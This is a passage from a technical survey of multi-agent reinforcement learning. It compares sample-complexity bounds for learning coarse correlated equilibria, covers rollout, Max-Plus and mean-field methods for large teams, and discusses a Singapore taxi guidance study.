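With ten players, five actions each, 1,000 states, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, Q-FTRL needs $5 \times 10^8$ draws if we ignore constants and logarithms. The estimated-game method needs $9.8 \times 10^{13}$, about 195,000 times as many. Q-FTRL's advantage is smaller under the full formulas. Its bound contains the fourth power of a logarithm, which multiplies the draws by about 1.8 million here. Even with its unspecified constant set to 1, the bound is $9 \times 10^{14}$ draws for 99% confidence. The simple bound for the estimated game, which has explicit constants, is $1.2 \times 10^{16}$, only 13 times as many. With 15 players the ratio would be in the tens of thousands.

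A simpler method has a better guarantee in this example. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mainly studies players who distrust their simulator, but the method also covers players who trust it. In each round the program draws one joint action from the current policies and one next state, and all players learn from this single draw. Each player then learns only about the action it happened to choose, so it needs more rounds, but the total is about

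$$\frac{H^5 S\max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ten players and ten steps, this leading term is the same as Q-FTRL's. Wang's explicit constants give $3.9 \times 10^{12}$ draws in the example. At a million draws per second, that takes 45 days, compared with 29 years for Q-FTRL's bound and 370 years for the estimated game. The actual errors may be much smaller than any of these bounds.

### Learning by playing: V-learning

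Without a simulator, a player sees only the result of the action it takes. The V-learning algorithm, from the 2021 paper of the same name, handles this with a bandit algorithm, a no-regret rule that needs only the payoffs of chosen actions. For each state and number of steps left, each player keeps a separate bandit algorithm and a value. With $h$ steps left, the value starts at $h$, the highest possible return. On the $t$-th visit to state $s$ with $h$ steps left, each player does the following.

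1. Draw an action from the current policy for $s$ and $h$, and observe its own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. Move the value towards the new result, using at most $h$:
$$V[s,h] \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V[s,h] + \alpha_t\big(r + V[s',h-1] + \beta_t\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$
3. Pass the action and $r + V[s',h-1]$ to the bandit algorithm, which updates the policy.

The bonus $\beta_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ and keeps the values optimistic. No player needs to see the others' actions or rewards, or to communicate while learning.

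The output is more complicated because all steps learn at once. When a player updated its policy at one state, the value of the next state reflected how the players were behaving there at the time, and the output has to reproduce that behaviour. The players first draw a random episode. At the first state, they pick one of the visits to it before that episode, with recent visits more likely, and use their policies from that visit. At each later state, they do the same, but pick only among visits before the episode they last selected. They can therefore play differently in the same state, with the same number of steps left, depending on how they got there. A shared random seed ensures that they all pick the same visits.

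*V-Learning* proves that this gives an $\varepsilon$-CCE after about $H^5 S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $H^6 S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ steps. The lower bound is $H^3 S \max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so only the dependence on the horizon could still be improved. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reaches the same rate with a version that divides the visits to each state into stages. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) applies a similar scheme to games in which the other players matter only through an aggregate, such as the total traffic on a road.

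### SPoCMAR: a policy that ignores history

Daskalakis and colleagues wanted an output that depends only on the state and step, while avoiding the product of the action counts. Their algorithm, SPoCMAR, finishes learning at later steps before it moves to earlier ones, as Q-FTRL does. Without a simulator, the players have to reach a state before they can learn there, so SPoCMAR proceeds in stages and builds a policy cover, which is a collection of policies that reach different states.

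1. Starting from the last step, take each step in turn. Run many episodes with each policy in the cover, and with random play, to reach that step. There, let every player choose its action with a bandit algorithm.
2. For each state that the cover reaches often enough, record the joint actions played and the average return. The new policy picks one of the recorded joint actions at random. Give all other states the highest possible value, which makes players want to go there.
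3. Run the new policy from the start and estimate how often it reaches each state at each step. If it often reaches a state that the cover missed, add it to the cover and begin another stage. Otherwise, return it.

When the algorithm stops, its policy rarely reaches any state with an artificially high value, so those values hardly affect the result. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most about $H^{10}S^3\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, which is $H^5S^2/\varepsilon$ times as many as V-learning needs. The players also need shared random bits during learning so that they can replay the recorded joint actions together, whereas V-learning needs them only after learning.

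The next table compares the methods in the same example as before, again without constants and logarithms.

| Method | How it samples | Draws or steps | In the example | Policy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated game | simulator | $H^4S\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $9.8 \times 10^{13}$ | state and step |
| Q-FTRL | simulator | $H^4S\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $5 \times 10^8$ | state and step |
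| V-learning | playing | $H^6S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $5 \times 10^9$ | states visited |
| SPoCMAR | playing | $H^{11}S^3\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^3$ | $5 \times 10^{20}$ | state and step |

SPoCMAR's bound is polynomial in every quantity, but this helps only when there are many players. In this example, the same kind of count gives about $10^{18}$ steps for the many-player version of Nash-VI, and SPoCMAR's bound is smaller only with 14 or more players.

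Storage is also a problem. *V-Learning* states that its algorithm stores $HSK\sum_i A_i$ numbers for $K$ episodes, or $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ in the example. Each episode changes a player's policy at only $H$ combinations of state and step, so a program that stores only the changes needs $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ numbers. A complete table with a probability for every joint action would be smaller, with $9.8 \times 10^{10}$ entries. With 20 players, however, the table would grow to about $10^{18}$ entries, while V-learning's storage would only double.

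The last stage of SPoCMAR can record around $5 \times 10^{15}$ joint actions in the example. But since its policy depends only on the state and step, the program can keep a random sample of the joint actions recorded for each state and step. By Hoeffding's inequality, samples of 372,000 joint actions are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that no player's possible gain grows by more than 1. The same method works for Q-FTRL.

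### Players who guard against errors in the model

A cautious player may want a policy that works even if the simulator is wrong. In Wang's main result, from November 2026, each player $i$ assumes that the true next-state probabilities may differ from the simulator's, with up to $\rho_i$ of the probability moved to other states, and values every plan and every deviation by its worst-case return. In a robust CCE, no player can raise its worst-case return by ignoring the plan.

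One draw per joint action is no longer enough. Suppose a joint action leads to two states with equal probability, one worth 1 and the other 0, and $\rho = 1/2$. In the worst case all the probability moves to the bad state, so the joint action is worth 0. But a program that draws a single next state computes the worst case as if that state were certain. It gets 1/2 if it draws the good state and 0 if it draws the bad one. The average is 1/4, and further single draws don't remove this error.

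Wang's program therefore draws a batch of next states for the joint action that the players chose, and each player applies its own worst case to the whole batch. With $m$ draws, the average error is at most $R/(2\sqrt m)$, where $R$ is the range of the next states' values. The number of states doesn't matter. Both the number of rounds and the batch size grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the total grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$:

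$$\frac{H^5 D^4 S\max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^4}, \qquad D = \max_i \min\{H, 1/\rho_i\}.$$

The best earlier bound for the same kind of uncertainty was $H^3DS\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$. In the example with ten players and $\rho_i = 0.1$, where $D = 10$, the new bound is about 20 times smaller at $\varepsilon = 1$ but about five times larger at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$ may not be necessary, since the known lower bound grows only like $1/\varepsilon^2$. Lowering it would take a better estimator or a different analysis, because the batch error can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt m$.

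### Fewer rounds and stricter independence

Other recent work reduces the number of rounds instead of the number of samples. With ordinary no-regret rules, the error in a one-step game falls like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) achieves $\log T/T$ in games with many states. If all constants were 1, an error of 0.01 would take about 650 rounds instead of 10,000. The faster rate can't apply to samples, because by the lower bounds above their number must still grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. It is useful when the program can compute expected payoffs accurately.

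Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method finds accurate CCEs in discounted games when players learn independently, under the unproved assumption that PPAD problems take nearly exponential time. Their notion of independence must be stricter than V-learning's, since players can cut a discounted game off after enough steps, run V-learning, and use a shared seed to assemble a CCE from their stored policies. For the stricter setting, they give an algorithm that takes less than exponential time.

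### What a coarse correlated equilibrium gives up

All these methods find a CCE. To follow it, the players in general need a shared random signal that determines which round, visit or recorded joint action to use.

The plan may also include actions that no Nash equilibrium would use. In the earlier example with three actions, middle's payoff was always 1 less than top's, yet a CCE used middle half the time. The theorem doesn't exclude such plans, but Q-FTRL's exponential update would tend to avoid them. With the numbers above, middle would have a ninth of top's probability in the last round, and less with more rounds. *V-Learning* can exclude such plans with a different bandit algorithm, which also ensures that a player has no regret about not replacing one action with another every time it used the first. The result is a correlated equilibrium, and the number of episodes in the bound grows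 by another factor of $\max_i A_i$, which is five in the example.

### Why many-player Nash equilibria are out of reach

No method of this kind can find approximate Nash equilibria in all games with many players. Consider a one-step game with $n$ players and two actions each, in which a program can query everyone's payoffs at any joint action. Babichenko proved in 2014 that, for some constants $\varepsilon, c > 0$, the program needs at least $2^{cn}$ queries to find a Nash equilibrium in which every action that a player uses is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. In a 2016 paper on two-player games, Rubinstein proved a bound of the same form for ordinary $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibria, where a player may sometimes use a bad action.

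These bounds hold however fast the computer is and, unlike the hardness results for two players, don't depend on an unproved assumption. But they only describe how the number of queries grows, and $c$ may be small, so we can't use them to calculate how many queries a ten-player game needs. They also apply only to finding an equilibrium. A program can check a proposed one by estimating the average payoff of each player's actions, with the other players' actions drawn from their policies. With payoffs between 0 and 1, about 92,000 queries are enough to estimate all 50 average payoffs to within 0.05 with 99% probability.

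The bounds don't apply to some classes of games. Daskalakis and colleagues note that approximate CCE and Nash equilibria are equivalent when the players take turns, so SPoCMAR finds a Nash equilibrium for any number of players.

Another class is zero-sum polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player, uses the same action in all of them, and all payoffs sum to zero. Suppose each player randomises independently, using its marginal distribution from an $\varepsilon$-CCE. The expected payoff of a fixed action is the same as under the CCE, because it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one opponent. Each player's best fixed action earns at most $\varepsilon$ more than the player's CCE payoff, and the CCE payoffs sum to zero, so the best fixed actions of all $n$ players earn at most $n\varepsilon$ in total. The payoffs from independent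 randomisation also sum to zero, so the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at most $n\varepsilon$. Because no gain is negative, each player can gain at most $n\varepsilon$. With two players, this is the usual result for zero-sum games.

The argument also works over several steps if a single player controls the transitions in each state, because every stage game then has the same form. A paper on such games, cited by Farina and colleagues, calls this effect "equilibrium collapse".

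Games with a shared reward avoid the product of the action sets for a different reason. A program can start from any joint action and let one player at a time switch if this raises the reward by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this can happen at most nine times. In a one-step game with ten players and five actions each, the program checks at most 40 alternatives before each switch and at most 40 more after the last one. It therefore reaches a 0.1-Nash equilibrium after at most about 400 queries, whereas querying every joint action would take 9,765,625. The same method works in potential games, where one function of the joint action rises by exactly as much as the switching player gains. However, the equilibrium it finds may give the players much less than the best joint action would.

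## Large teams: choosing agent by agent, counting agents, and the Singapore taxi study

When all agents share one reward, a planner can pick the joint action with the highest expected return at every state, as the shared-reward version of FiniteVI does, instead of choosing between equilibria. But it must still maximize over every joint action, and 100 agents with five actions each have about $8 \times 10^{69}$ of them. Learning a CCE avoids enumerating joint actions for distinct players, but a CCE of a shared-reward game can be far worse than the best joint action. Planners for large teams instead let agents choose in turn, split the value into parts that each depend on a few agents, or treat agents as interchangeable and only count them.

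### Improving a simple policy one agent at a time

Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a base policy, which can be any simple rule that the agents could follow. The program improves on it during play. At each step, the agents choose in a fixed order:

1. Agent 1 tries each of its actions in simulation. The other agents follow the base policy now, and everyone follows it in all later steps. Agent 1 selects the action with the highest average return.
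2. Agent 2 does the same, with agent 1's new action held fixed and agents 3, 4 and so on still following the base policy.
3. When every agent has chosen, they carry out the joint action, observe the next state and start again.

For $n$ agents with $A$ actions each, the program tests $nA$ actions instead of $A^n$ joint actions. The amount of computation also grows slowly with the horizon, because the simulated games don't branch. If ten agents have five actions each and the program simulates 1,000 games of up to 20 steps for each action, a decision takes at most a million simulator calls.

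The new policy is never worse than the base policy if the average returns are exact. To see this for two agents, let $Q^b(s,a)$ be the expected return from joint action $a$ when everyone follows the base policy afterwards. Suppose the base policy chooses $(b_1,b_2)$ at $s$ and the agents choose $(a_1,a_2)$ instead. Then

$$Q^b(s,(a_1,a_2)) \;\ge\; Q^b(s,(a_1,b_2)) \;\ge\; Q^b(s,(b_1,b_2)).$$

The first inequality holds because agent 2 could have kept $b_2$, and the second because agent 1 could have kept $b_1$. The right-hand side is the return of the base policy. By induction on the number of steps left, the agents' later improvements cannot lower the left-hand side.

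With sampled returns, an agent may switch to a worse action. If every estimate is accurate to within $\Delta$, the program can prevent this by switching only when the estimated gain is more than $2\Delta$.

Bertsekas illustrates the method with spiders that hunt flies. Suppose two spiders stand at positions 6 and 8 on a line, and two flies sit still at 0 and 10. Each spider moves one place per step, and the base policy sends it towards the nearest fly, or to the right if there is a tie. Both spiders then go right. The second catches the fly at 10 after two steps. The first is then at 8 and needs eight more steps to reach the fly at 0, so the hunt takes ten steps. With rollout, the first spider finds that one step left would shorten the hunt to eight steps. At its next decision it finds that another step left would shorten it to six, the fewest possible. The spiders divide the flies between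 them, although the base policy does not take the other spider into account.

### Where agent-by-agent choice gets stuck

Rollout can improve a policy only if some agent can improve it alone. Adapted from costs to rewards, one of Bertsekas's examples has a single state and this shared reward:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1 | 0 |
| **Second** | 0 | 2 |

If the base policy has both agents choose their first action, the reward is 1. Either agent would lower it to 0 by switching alone, so neither switches, and they get half the reward they could.

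The order in which agents choose can also affect the reward. Suppose the base policy has agent 1 choose its second action and agent 2 its first, for a reward of 0. If agent 1 chooses before agent 2, it switches to its first action, and the agents end up with a reward of 1. If agent 2 chooses before agent 1, it switches to its second action, and they get 2.

A program can repeat the procedure, using each improved policy as the next base policy. Bertsekas proves for discounted problems that this ends after finitely many rounds at a policy that no single agent can improve. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of the shared-reward game, but the table shows that it can be a poor one. Bertsekas expects rollout to stop at such a policy only rarely in practice, because base policies are usually crude enough that some agent can do better by changing its action.

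Testing every joint action would find the reward of 2 here, but it takes more computation than choosing agent by agent. According to *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning* (2022), it is not known in general whether testing every joint action gives better policies over several steps.

The agents must choose one after another, or at least know what those before them have chosen. Suppose two agents share a reward of 2 if they choose different actions, 1 if both choose the first action and 0 if both choose the second. If both start with the first action, each can raise the reward to 2 by switching alone. But if they decide in parallel, both switch and the reward falls to 0. Agents with a common random seed can coordinate without sending messages, since each can compute the whole sequence of choices and carry out its own part.

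### Splitting the value into small groups

The reward of 2 is easy to find if the program examines both agents' actions together. With many agents this is still possible if each agent's actions matter mainly to a few others. Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs*, draw a graph with an edge between any two agents that need to coordinate, and write the value of a joint action as

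$$Q(a) = \sum_i Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j),$$

where the second sum runs over the edges. Ten agents in a line with five actions each have nine edges, so the pair tables have only 225 entries.

Variable elimination finds the best joint action exactly. In the line, it starts at one end and finds agent 10's best reply to each of agent 9's five actions. It adds the values of these replies to agent 9's values, which removes agent 10 from the problem. It does the same for agent 9, and so on down to agent 1, which picks its best action. It then goes back along the line and reads off each agent's reply. This takes about 225 comparisons.

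Denser graphs are harder because eliminating an agent connects all its neighbours, and their joint effect then needs a new table. In a 10-by-10 grid where each agent interacts with those next to it, every elimination order eventually produces a table for at least ten agents, which has at least 9,765,625 entries.

Choudhury and colleagues use a cheaper method called Max-Plus. Each agent $i$ repeatedly sends each neighbour $j$ a short list of numbers, one for every action $b$ of $j$:

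$$M_{i \to j}(b) = \max_{x}\Big[Q_{ij}(x,b) + Q_i(x) + \sum_{v} M_{v \to i}(x)\Big].$$

Here $x$ runs over agent $i$'s actions and $v$ over its neighbours other than $j$. The message is the best value that $i$, and the agents beyond it, can contribute if $j$ takes action $b$. After some rounds, each agent picks the action with the highest total of its own value and the messages it has received. A round takes time proportional to the number of edges, and the program can stop after any round. The messages stop changing after finitely many rounds if the graph has no cycles, but may never do so if it has one, because an agent's own message can travel round the cycle and come back to it.

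They combined Max-Plus with a tree search that stores average returns for single actions and pairs of actions instead of joint actions. In one test, each agent decides when to reboot one computer in a network. With 32 computers in a ring, a decision took about 16 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for variable elimination, and the rewards were similar. An ordinary tree search ran out of memory with more than eight agents.

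In another test, up to 48 delivery drones with ten actions each had to reach four landing areas without colliding. The program connected drones that were close together or had the same landing area, so the graph changed during play. With 48 drones, each had 11.8 neighbours on average, which gives about 283 edges and 29,000 stored averages per state, compared with $10^{48}$ joint actions. Max-Plus handled this case, but variable elimination ran out of memory on much smaller ones. With eight drones, variable elimination took about 40 seconds per decision and Max-Plus took one second.

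These results have no error bound. A person has to specify which groups of agents need to coordinate, and the true value may not split into parts for those groups even if each reward does. In the computer network, a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail, and their failure puts their own neighbours at risk. A decision can therefore affect more distant machines as the horizon gets longer.

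### Counting agents instead of naming them

Pair tables are also of little use when everyone in a crowd affects everyone else, as taxis do when they compete for the same passengers. But the taxis may be interchangeable. If the rewards and the chances of each next state depend only on how many agents are in each condition, the program needn't record which agents they are. For $N$ agents and $c$ conditions, the number of states then falls from $c^N$ to

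$$\binom{N+c-1}{c-1}.$$

For a fixed number of conditions, the number of states after counting agents is polynomial in $N$. With 500 agents and two conditions, there are 501 states instead of $3 \times 10^{150}$. With three conditions there are 125,751, and an exact backward method is feasible. With the ten conditions of the earlier example, counting reduces $10^{500}$ states to about $6 \times 10^{18}$, which is still too many for an exact method.

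The number of joint actions shrinks in the same way, because all that matters is how many agents in each condition take each action. If all 500 agents are in the same condition and have five actions, there are 2.7 billion combinations of counts instead of $3 \times 10^{349}$ joint actions.

Counting also works for agents with separate interests. Nash showed that every finite game has an equilibrium in which interchangeable players use the same strategy. The backward method can therefore search for one shared policy that depends on an agent's own condition, the counts and the number of steps left. Agents can differ in type if the type is included in the condition, but this increases $c$.

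### Planning for a sample of the agents

A planner can learn about a large team by sampling a few of its agents, much as an opinion poll estimates the views of a population. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider a team with one central agent and $n$ interchangeable local agents. The shared reward is the central agent's reward plus the average of the local agents' rewards. Their algorithm has two stages.

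1. **Planning.** Pretend that the team has only $k$ local agents, and solve this smaller problem by value iteration. Estimate each expected value from $m$ sampled next states.
2. **Play.** At every step, the central agent picks $k$ local agents at random and acts as if they were the whole team. Each local agent picks $k-1$ others at random and does the same.

The sampled share of agents in a given condition has a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, whatever the size of the team. With $k = 50$ that is about 0.07. The algorithm's error shrinks at the same rate. For a discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards of at most $\tilde r$ per step, the expected return is within

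$$\frac{\tilde r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{n-k+1}{2nk}\,\ell} \;+\; \frac{4}{\sqrt{k}}$$

of the best possible, with high probability. Here $\ell$ is a logarithm that depends on $k$, the discount factor and the numbers of conditions and actions. By the usual conversion, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ corresponds to $H^2$ in a game with $H$ steps.

The rate is much more encouraging than the bound itself. With 1,000 local agents that each have five conditions and three actions, a central agent with five actions, $\tilde r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, no return exceeds 10. At $k = 50$ the bound is about 51, which guarantees nothing. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most 1, the sample must include 997 of the 1,000 agents. Anand and colleagues also point out that $k$ can be as small as $\log n$, which makes computation grow extremely slowly with the size of the team. For a million agents this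 means sampling about 14, but $1/\sqrt{14}$ is still 0.27 before multiplying by any constants.

A stronger restriction is that a local agent's next condition may depend only on its own condition and action and on the central agent's state, so local agents can't interfere with each other. Taxis that compete for passengers violate this restriction, because each taxi's chance of a fare depends on how many others are nearby.

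### Alternating best responses

The planning stage above still has to cover the actions of all $k$ sampled agents. With the example's numbers and five states for the central agent, the planning table has about $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ entries at $k = 50$. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, reduce this to 7.9 million by optimising the central agent and the local agents in turn. They also assume limited communication. The central agent sees only its own state and $k$ sampled local agents, and each local agent sees only its own condition and the central agent's state. All local agents use the same policy.

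The March 2026 algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Hold the local policy fixed and compute a near-best reply for the central agent, by value iteration with $k$ local agents.
2. Hold the central policy fixed and compute a better local policy. The program simulates $k$ local agents and moves them one after another within each step, so it never has to list their joint actions.
3. After each of these computations, keep the new policy only if it raises the estimated return by more than a set tolerance. Stop if the estimate changes by no more than the tolerance.

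Every accepted policy raises the shared return by a minimum amount, so the process has to end. Anand and Karmarkar prove that it ends at a $2\eta$-Nash equilibrium with high probability, where

$$\eta = \frac{2\tilde r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\,|S_l|\,|A_g|\sqrt{k}\big)}{2k}} + \frac{5}{\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

$|S_l|$ is the number of local conditions and $|A_g|$ the number of central actions. The error again shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, but it now bounds how much an agent could gain by deviating within its restricted class of policies. The shared return may still be well below the best possible, as in the two-agent table. A Nash condition is also a weak requirement on one agent in a large team, because the agent's own reward makes up only $1/n$ of the average. A single idle agent among 1,000 may reduce the team's return very little. Changing the policy of all local agents at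 once, as the algorithm does, is a more useful test.

They simulated a warehouse with 1,000 robots in five zones. A dispatcher chooses a priority zone after looking at $k$ robots, and each robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring zone. A robot earns 10 per step in the priority zone and at most 1 elsewhere, apart from a small bonus or penalty for its action. For each $k$ from 1 to 50, they trained policies 15 times and tested them over 100 steps. The return generally rose with $k$, and so did the computing time. A dispatcher that sampled 35 robots steered resources to the most crowded zone more than twice as often as one that sampled a single robot.

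In a second simulation, 500 robots had continuous positions on a line, and small neural networks replaced the tables. The robots started in two clusters, with 55% in the larger one. A single sampled robot comes from the larger cluster 55% of the time, while most of a sample of 75 robots come from it about 83% of the time. The return again rose with $k$, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

The theorem can't explain how well this worked, because at $k = 50$ its formula allows an agent to gain about 22,000 by deviating, while no return in the first simulation could exceed 290. Anand and Karmarkar say that the simulations test the predicted trade-off between reward and computing time and don't use the theorem's conservative sample sizes. They report rewards, which don't show how much an agent could gain by deviating.

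### Why large populations can still be unpredictable

Another approach treats the population as infinite, so chance averages out and the share of players in each condition follows a predictable path. In such a mean-field game, a player's policy needs to depend only on the player's own condition and the current step. In equilibrium, that policy is a best response to the predicted path.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, asked how well this policy works when $N$ real players use it. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the most that any one player can gain by deviating is at most of order

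$$\frac{H^3}{\sqrt N} \ \text{ if } L = 1, \qquad \frac{H^2\,(L^H-1)}{(L-1)\sqrt N} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

$L$ limits how much a difference between two population distributions can grow in one step. With 20 steps and constants of 1, limiting the gain to at most 1 takes 64 million players when $L = 1$ and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ when $L = 2$.

They also prove that this exponential growth can happen. In their example, each player starts on the left or right with equal probability. Every two steps, each player moves to a side at random, and is more likely to move to the side that was more crowded. In the mean-field solution, the split is even at the end of each two-step round. With a finite number of players, though, the initial split is uneven by about $1/\sqrt N$, and each round multiplies the difference by about five. With a million players, the initial difference of about 0.001 becomes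 large after roughly nine steps. A hundred times as many players would delay this by only about three steps. Eventually almost everyone is on one side, and a player who takes advantage of this can gain an amount proportional to $H$. To prevent this, the number of players has to grow like $2^H$.

The players go wrong because they follow a prediction and never look at the actual crowd. Replanning from the observed counts at each step avoids this particular error. The problem also can't arise this way if a player's transitions don't depend on the population, since $L$ is then at most 1.

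Mean-field equilibria can also be hard to compute. The backward method needs the population at each later step, which depends on policies at earlier steps that it hasn't computed yet. Yardim and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon problem is PPAD-complete even if transitions don't depend on the population. The problem becomes tractable if the rewards are also "monotone", which roughly means that players prefer less crowded conditions.

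### Guiding taxis in Singapore

Agussurja and Lau (2012), in *Toward Large-Scale Agent Guidance in an Urban Taxi Service*, applied the sampled backward method to a real planning problem. Singapore had about 24,000 taxis in 2009. Using a large operator's records for July of that year, they found that taxis spent roughly half of their operating hours cruising without a passenger. Drivers tended to gather in zones with many trips, where they waited for the same customers and couldn't see how many other taxis were already there.

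The study covers 15 connected zones in and around the central business district. It includes 500 taxis and only passengers who travel within the area. Each taxi is cruising in a zone, carrying a passenger from one zone to another, or off duty in a zone. That makes 15 + 225 + 15 = 255 conditions per taxi and about $10^{1203}$ states for the fleet. Because the taxis are interchangeable, counting how many are in each condition reduces this to about $10^{208}$ states, which is still too many for any program to list.

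A step lasts one minute. A cruising taxi either stays in its zone or tries to move to an adjacent one, and all other taxis have no choice. In a zone with $\mu$ new passengers per minute and $n$ cruising taxis, each taxi finds a passenger with probability $\mu/n$. With two new passengers per minute, the chance is 12.5% for 16 taxis and 6.25% for 32. The formula gives a probability above 1 if there are more passengers than taxis. *Uncertain Congestion Games with Assorted Human Agent Populations* (2012), which models a similar fleet of self-interested taxis, assumes that every taxi finds a customer in that case.

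A taxi receives a reward of 1 for each minute with a passenger. For each minute of cruising, its reward is its chance of finding one. Agussurja and Lau solved two versions of the problem. In one, all drivers follow a central plan that maximises the fleet's total reward. In the other, each driver maximises their own total reward, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

A simplified example shows why the old behaviour was wasteful. Suppose one zone has four new passengers per minute, another has one, and there are 20 taxis. If all the taxis cruise in the busy zone, they pick up four passengers per minute. In equilibrium, 16 cruise in the busy zone and four in the quiet one. Each taxi then has a 25% chance of a fare per minute, and together they pick up all five passengers.

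The equilibrium is also the best plan for the fleet here, but not always. Suppose there are only seven taxis, and trips last two minutes from the busy zone and one minute from the quiet zone. If all seven cruise in the busy zone, each expects 4/7 × 2 ≈ 1.14 minutes with a passenger. A driver who moved to the quiet zone would get only 1 minute, so nobody moves. A central plan would send one taxi there, raising the fleet's total time with passengers from 8 to 9 minutes.

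They computed the policies with a backward method like FiniteVI, using the sparse sampling of Kearns and colleagues. The program looked two steps ahead and computed a new joint action every minute. For the cooperative version, it searched for the best joint action instead of an equilibrium.

They then simulated a weekday, with passengers waiting in a queue in each zone. Compared with a simulation of the drivers' existing behaviour, cruising time fell by about 30% under the cooperative policy and 20% under the equilibrium policy. Most of the reduction came at peak times. Both policies sent fewer taxis to busy zones and more to quiet ones. Agussurja and Lau regard 30% as what is theoretically possible and 20% as closer to what a real service could expect.

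### What the taxi study leaves unknown

Agussurja and Lau don't report how many next states they sampled or which algorithm solved the stage games. The original SparseGame could not have handled the taxi problem at any sample size, because it draws next states for every joint action. If half of the 500 taxis are cruising and each has just two options, there are about $2 \times 10^{75}$ joint actions. Even if the program only counts how many of the roughly 17 cruising taxis in each zone leave, about $7 \times 10^{18}$ combinations remain. The program must therefore have used some further shortcut.

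One possibility is to let one taxi at a time switch to a better zone until no taxi can gain by switching. In an ordinary congestion game, a player's payoff depends only on its chosen zone and the number of players there. Such games are potential games, so this method always ends at an equilibrium. With two steps of look-ahead, a taxi's payoff also depends on where all the others will be a minute later, so the argument may not apply. Nothing in the study shows whether the authors used this method.

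Without knowing the sample size and the solver, we can't calculate an error bound or say how much a driver could have gained by ignoring the guidance. The study doesn't measure that gain either. We also can't attribute all of the difference between 30% and 20% to drivers' self-interest, because some of it could come from sampling noise or from a solver that did better on one problem than on the other.

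The short look-ahead also means that a central plan might achieve more than 30%. A 15-minute fare counts for at most two minutes in the calculation, and sending a taxi to a busier area three minutes away shows no benefit. A longer horizon might save more cruising time, but the sampled tree would grow exponentially with the horizon.

Later work handled much larger taxi fleets by learning from simulated play. *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation For Collective Multiagent Planning* (2018) reports tests with 4,000 and 8,000 taxis. The taxis all aim to maximise the fleet's revenue, and their policies can depend on counts of other taxis. The program learns the policy together with an estimate of its value, so it doesn't have to build a new look-ahead tree every minute.

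## Learned values and proposed actions for very large games

A program that looks only two steps ahead, like the taxi program, ignores everything after that. It can account for later steps without building a deeper tree by estimating each player's return from the states where the tree stops. The estimates come from a value function, usually a neural network, which accepts any state, including those the program has not encountered before. In a ten-step game with two actions per player and five draws per joint action, the full sampled tree has about $5 \times 10^{11}$ endpoints, while a tree that stops after three steps has 8,000.

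### How errors build up over a fixed horizon

With a fixed number of steps, the program can learn the values backwards.

1. Sample some states, solve the last-step game at each of them, and fit $\hat V_i[s,1]$ to the players' payoffs.
2. For each larger number of steps left $h$, sample states again, build backup matrices from $\hat V_i[s',h-1]$, solve them, and fit $\hat V_i[s,h]$ to the payoffs.
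3. During play, solve the stage game at the current state, using the learned values of the next states.

Suppose that no learned value differs by more than $\varepsilon$ from the stage-game payoff it should match. We can treat these errors as if they were rewards. Imagine a second game with the same rules, except that each player receives an extra payment on reaching a state, equal to the fitting error there. The learned values are exactly right for this second game, so the policies are an exact Nash equilibrium of it. After the first step, a player collects at most $H-1$ extra payments, which add up to at most $(H-1)\varepsilon$ in either direction. Every return in the true game is therefore within $(H-1)\varepsilon$ of the return in the second game, and no player can gain more than

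$$2(H-1)\varepsilon$$

by deviating. With ten steps and errors of up to 0.05, this is 0.9. If the solver returns only approximate equilibria with an error of $\varepsilon_s$, the bound grows by $H\varepsilon_s$, as before. The argument also covers general-sum games, provided that all players use the same value function and the same selection function.

A deeper search reduces the damage because the program relies on learned values less often. If the players of the ten-step game search five steps ahead, follow that plan for five steps and then search to the end, only one extra payment matters, so the bound falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

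If the learned values of a zero-sum game are all within $e$ of the true values, each player's strategy at a stage guarantees at least the true value minus $2e$, whatever method produced the learned values. A lemma in *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) shows that such losses add up over the remaining steps, so the whole policy guarantees at least the game's value minus $2(H-1)e$.

Both bounds require small errors in every state, which training doesn't ensure. A network may be accurate in the states that ordinary play visits but badly wrong in others, and a player who deviates can steer the game towards those other states.

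### Errors in discounted games

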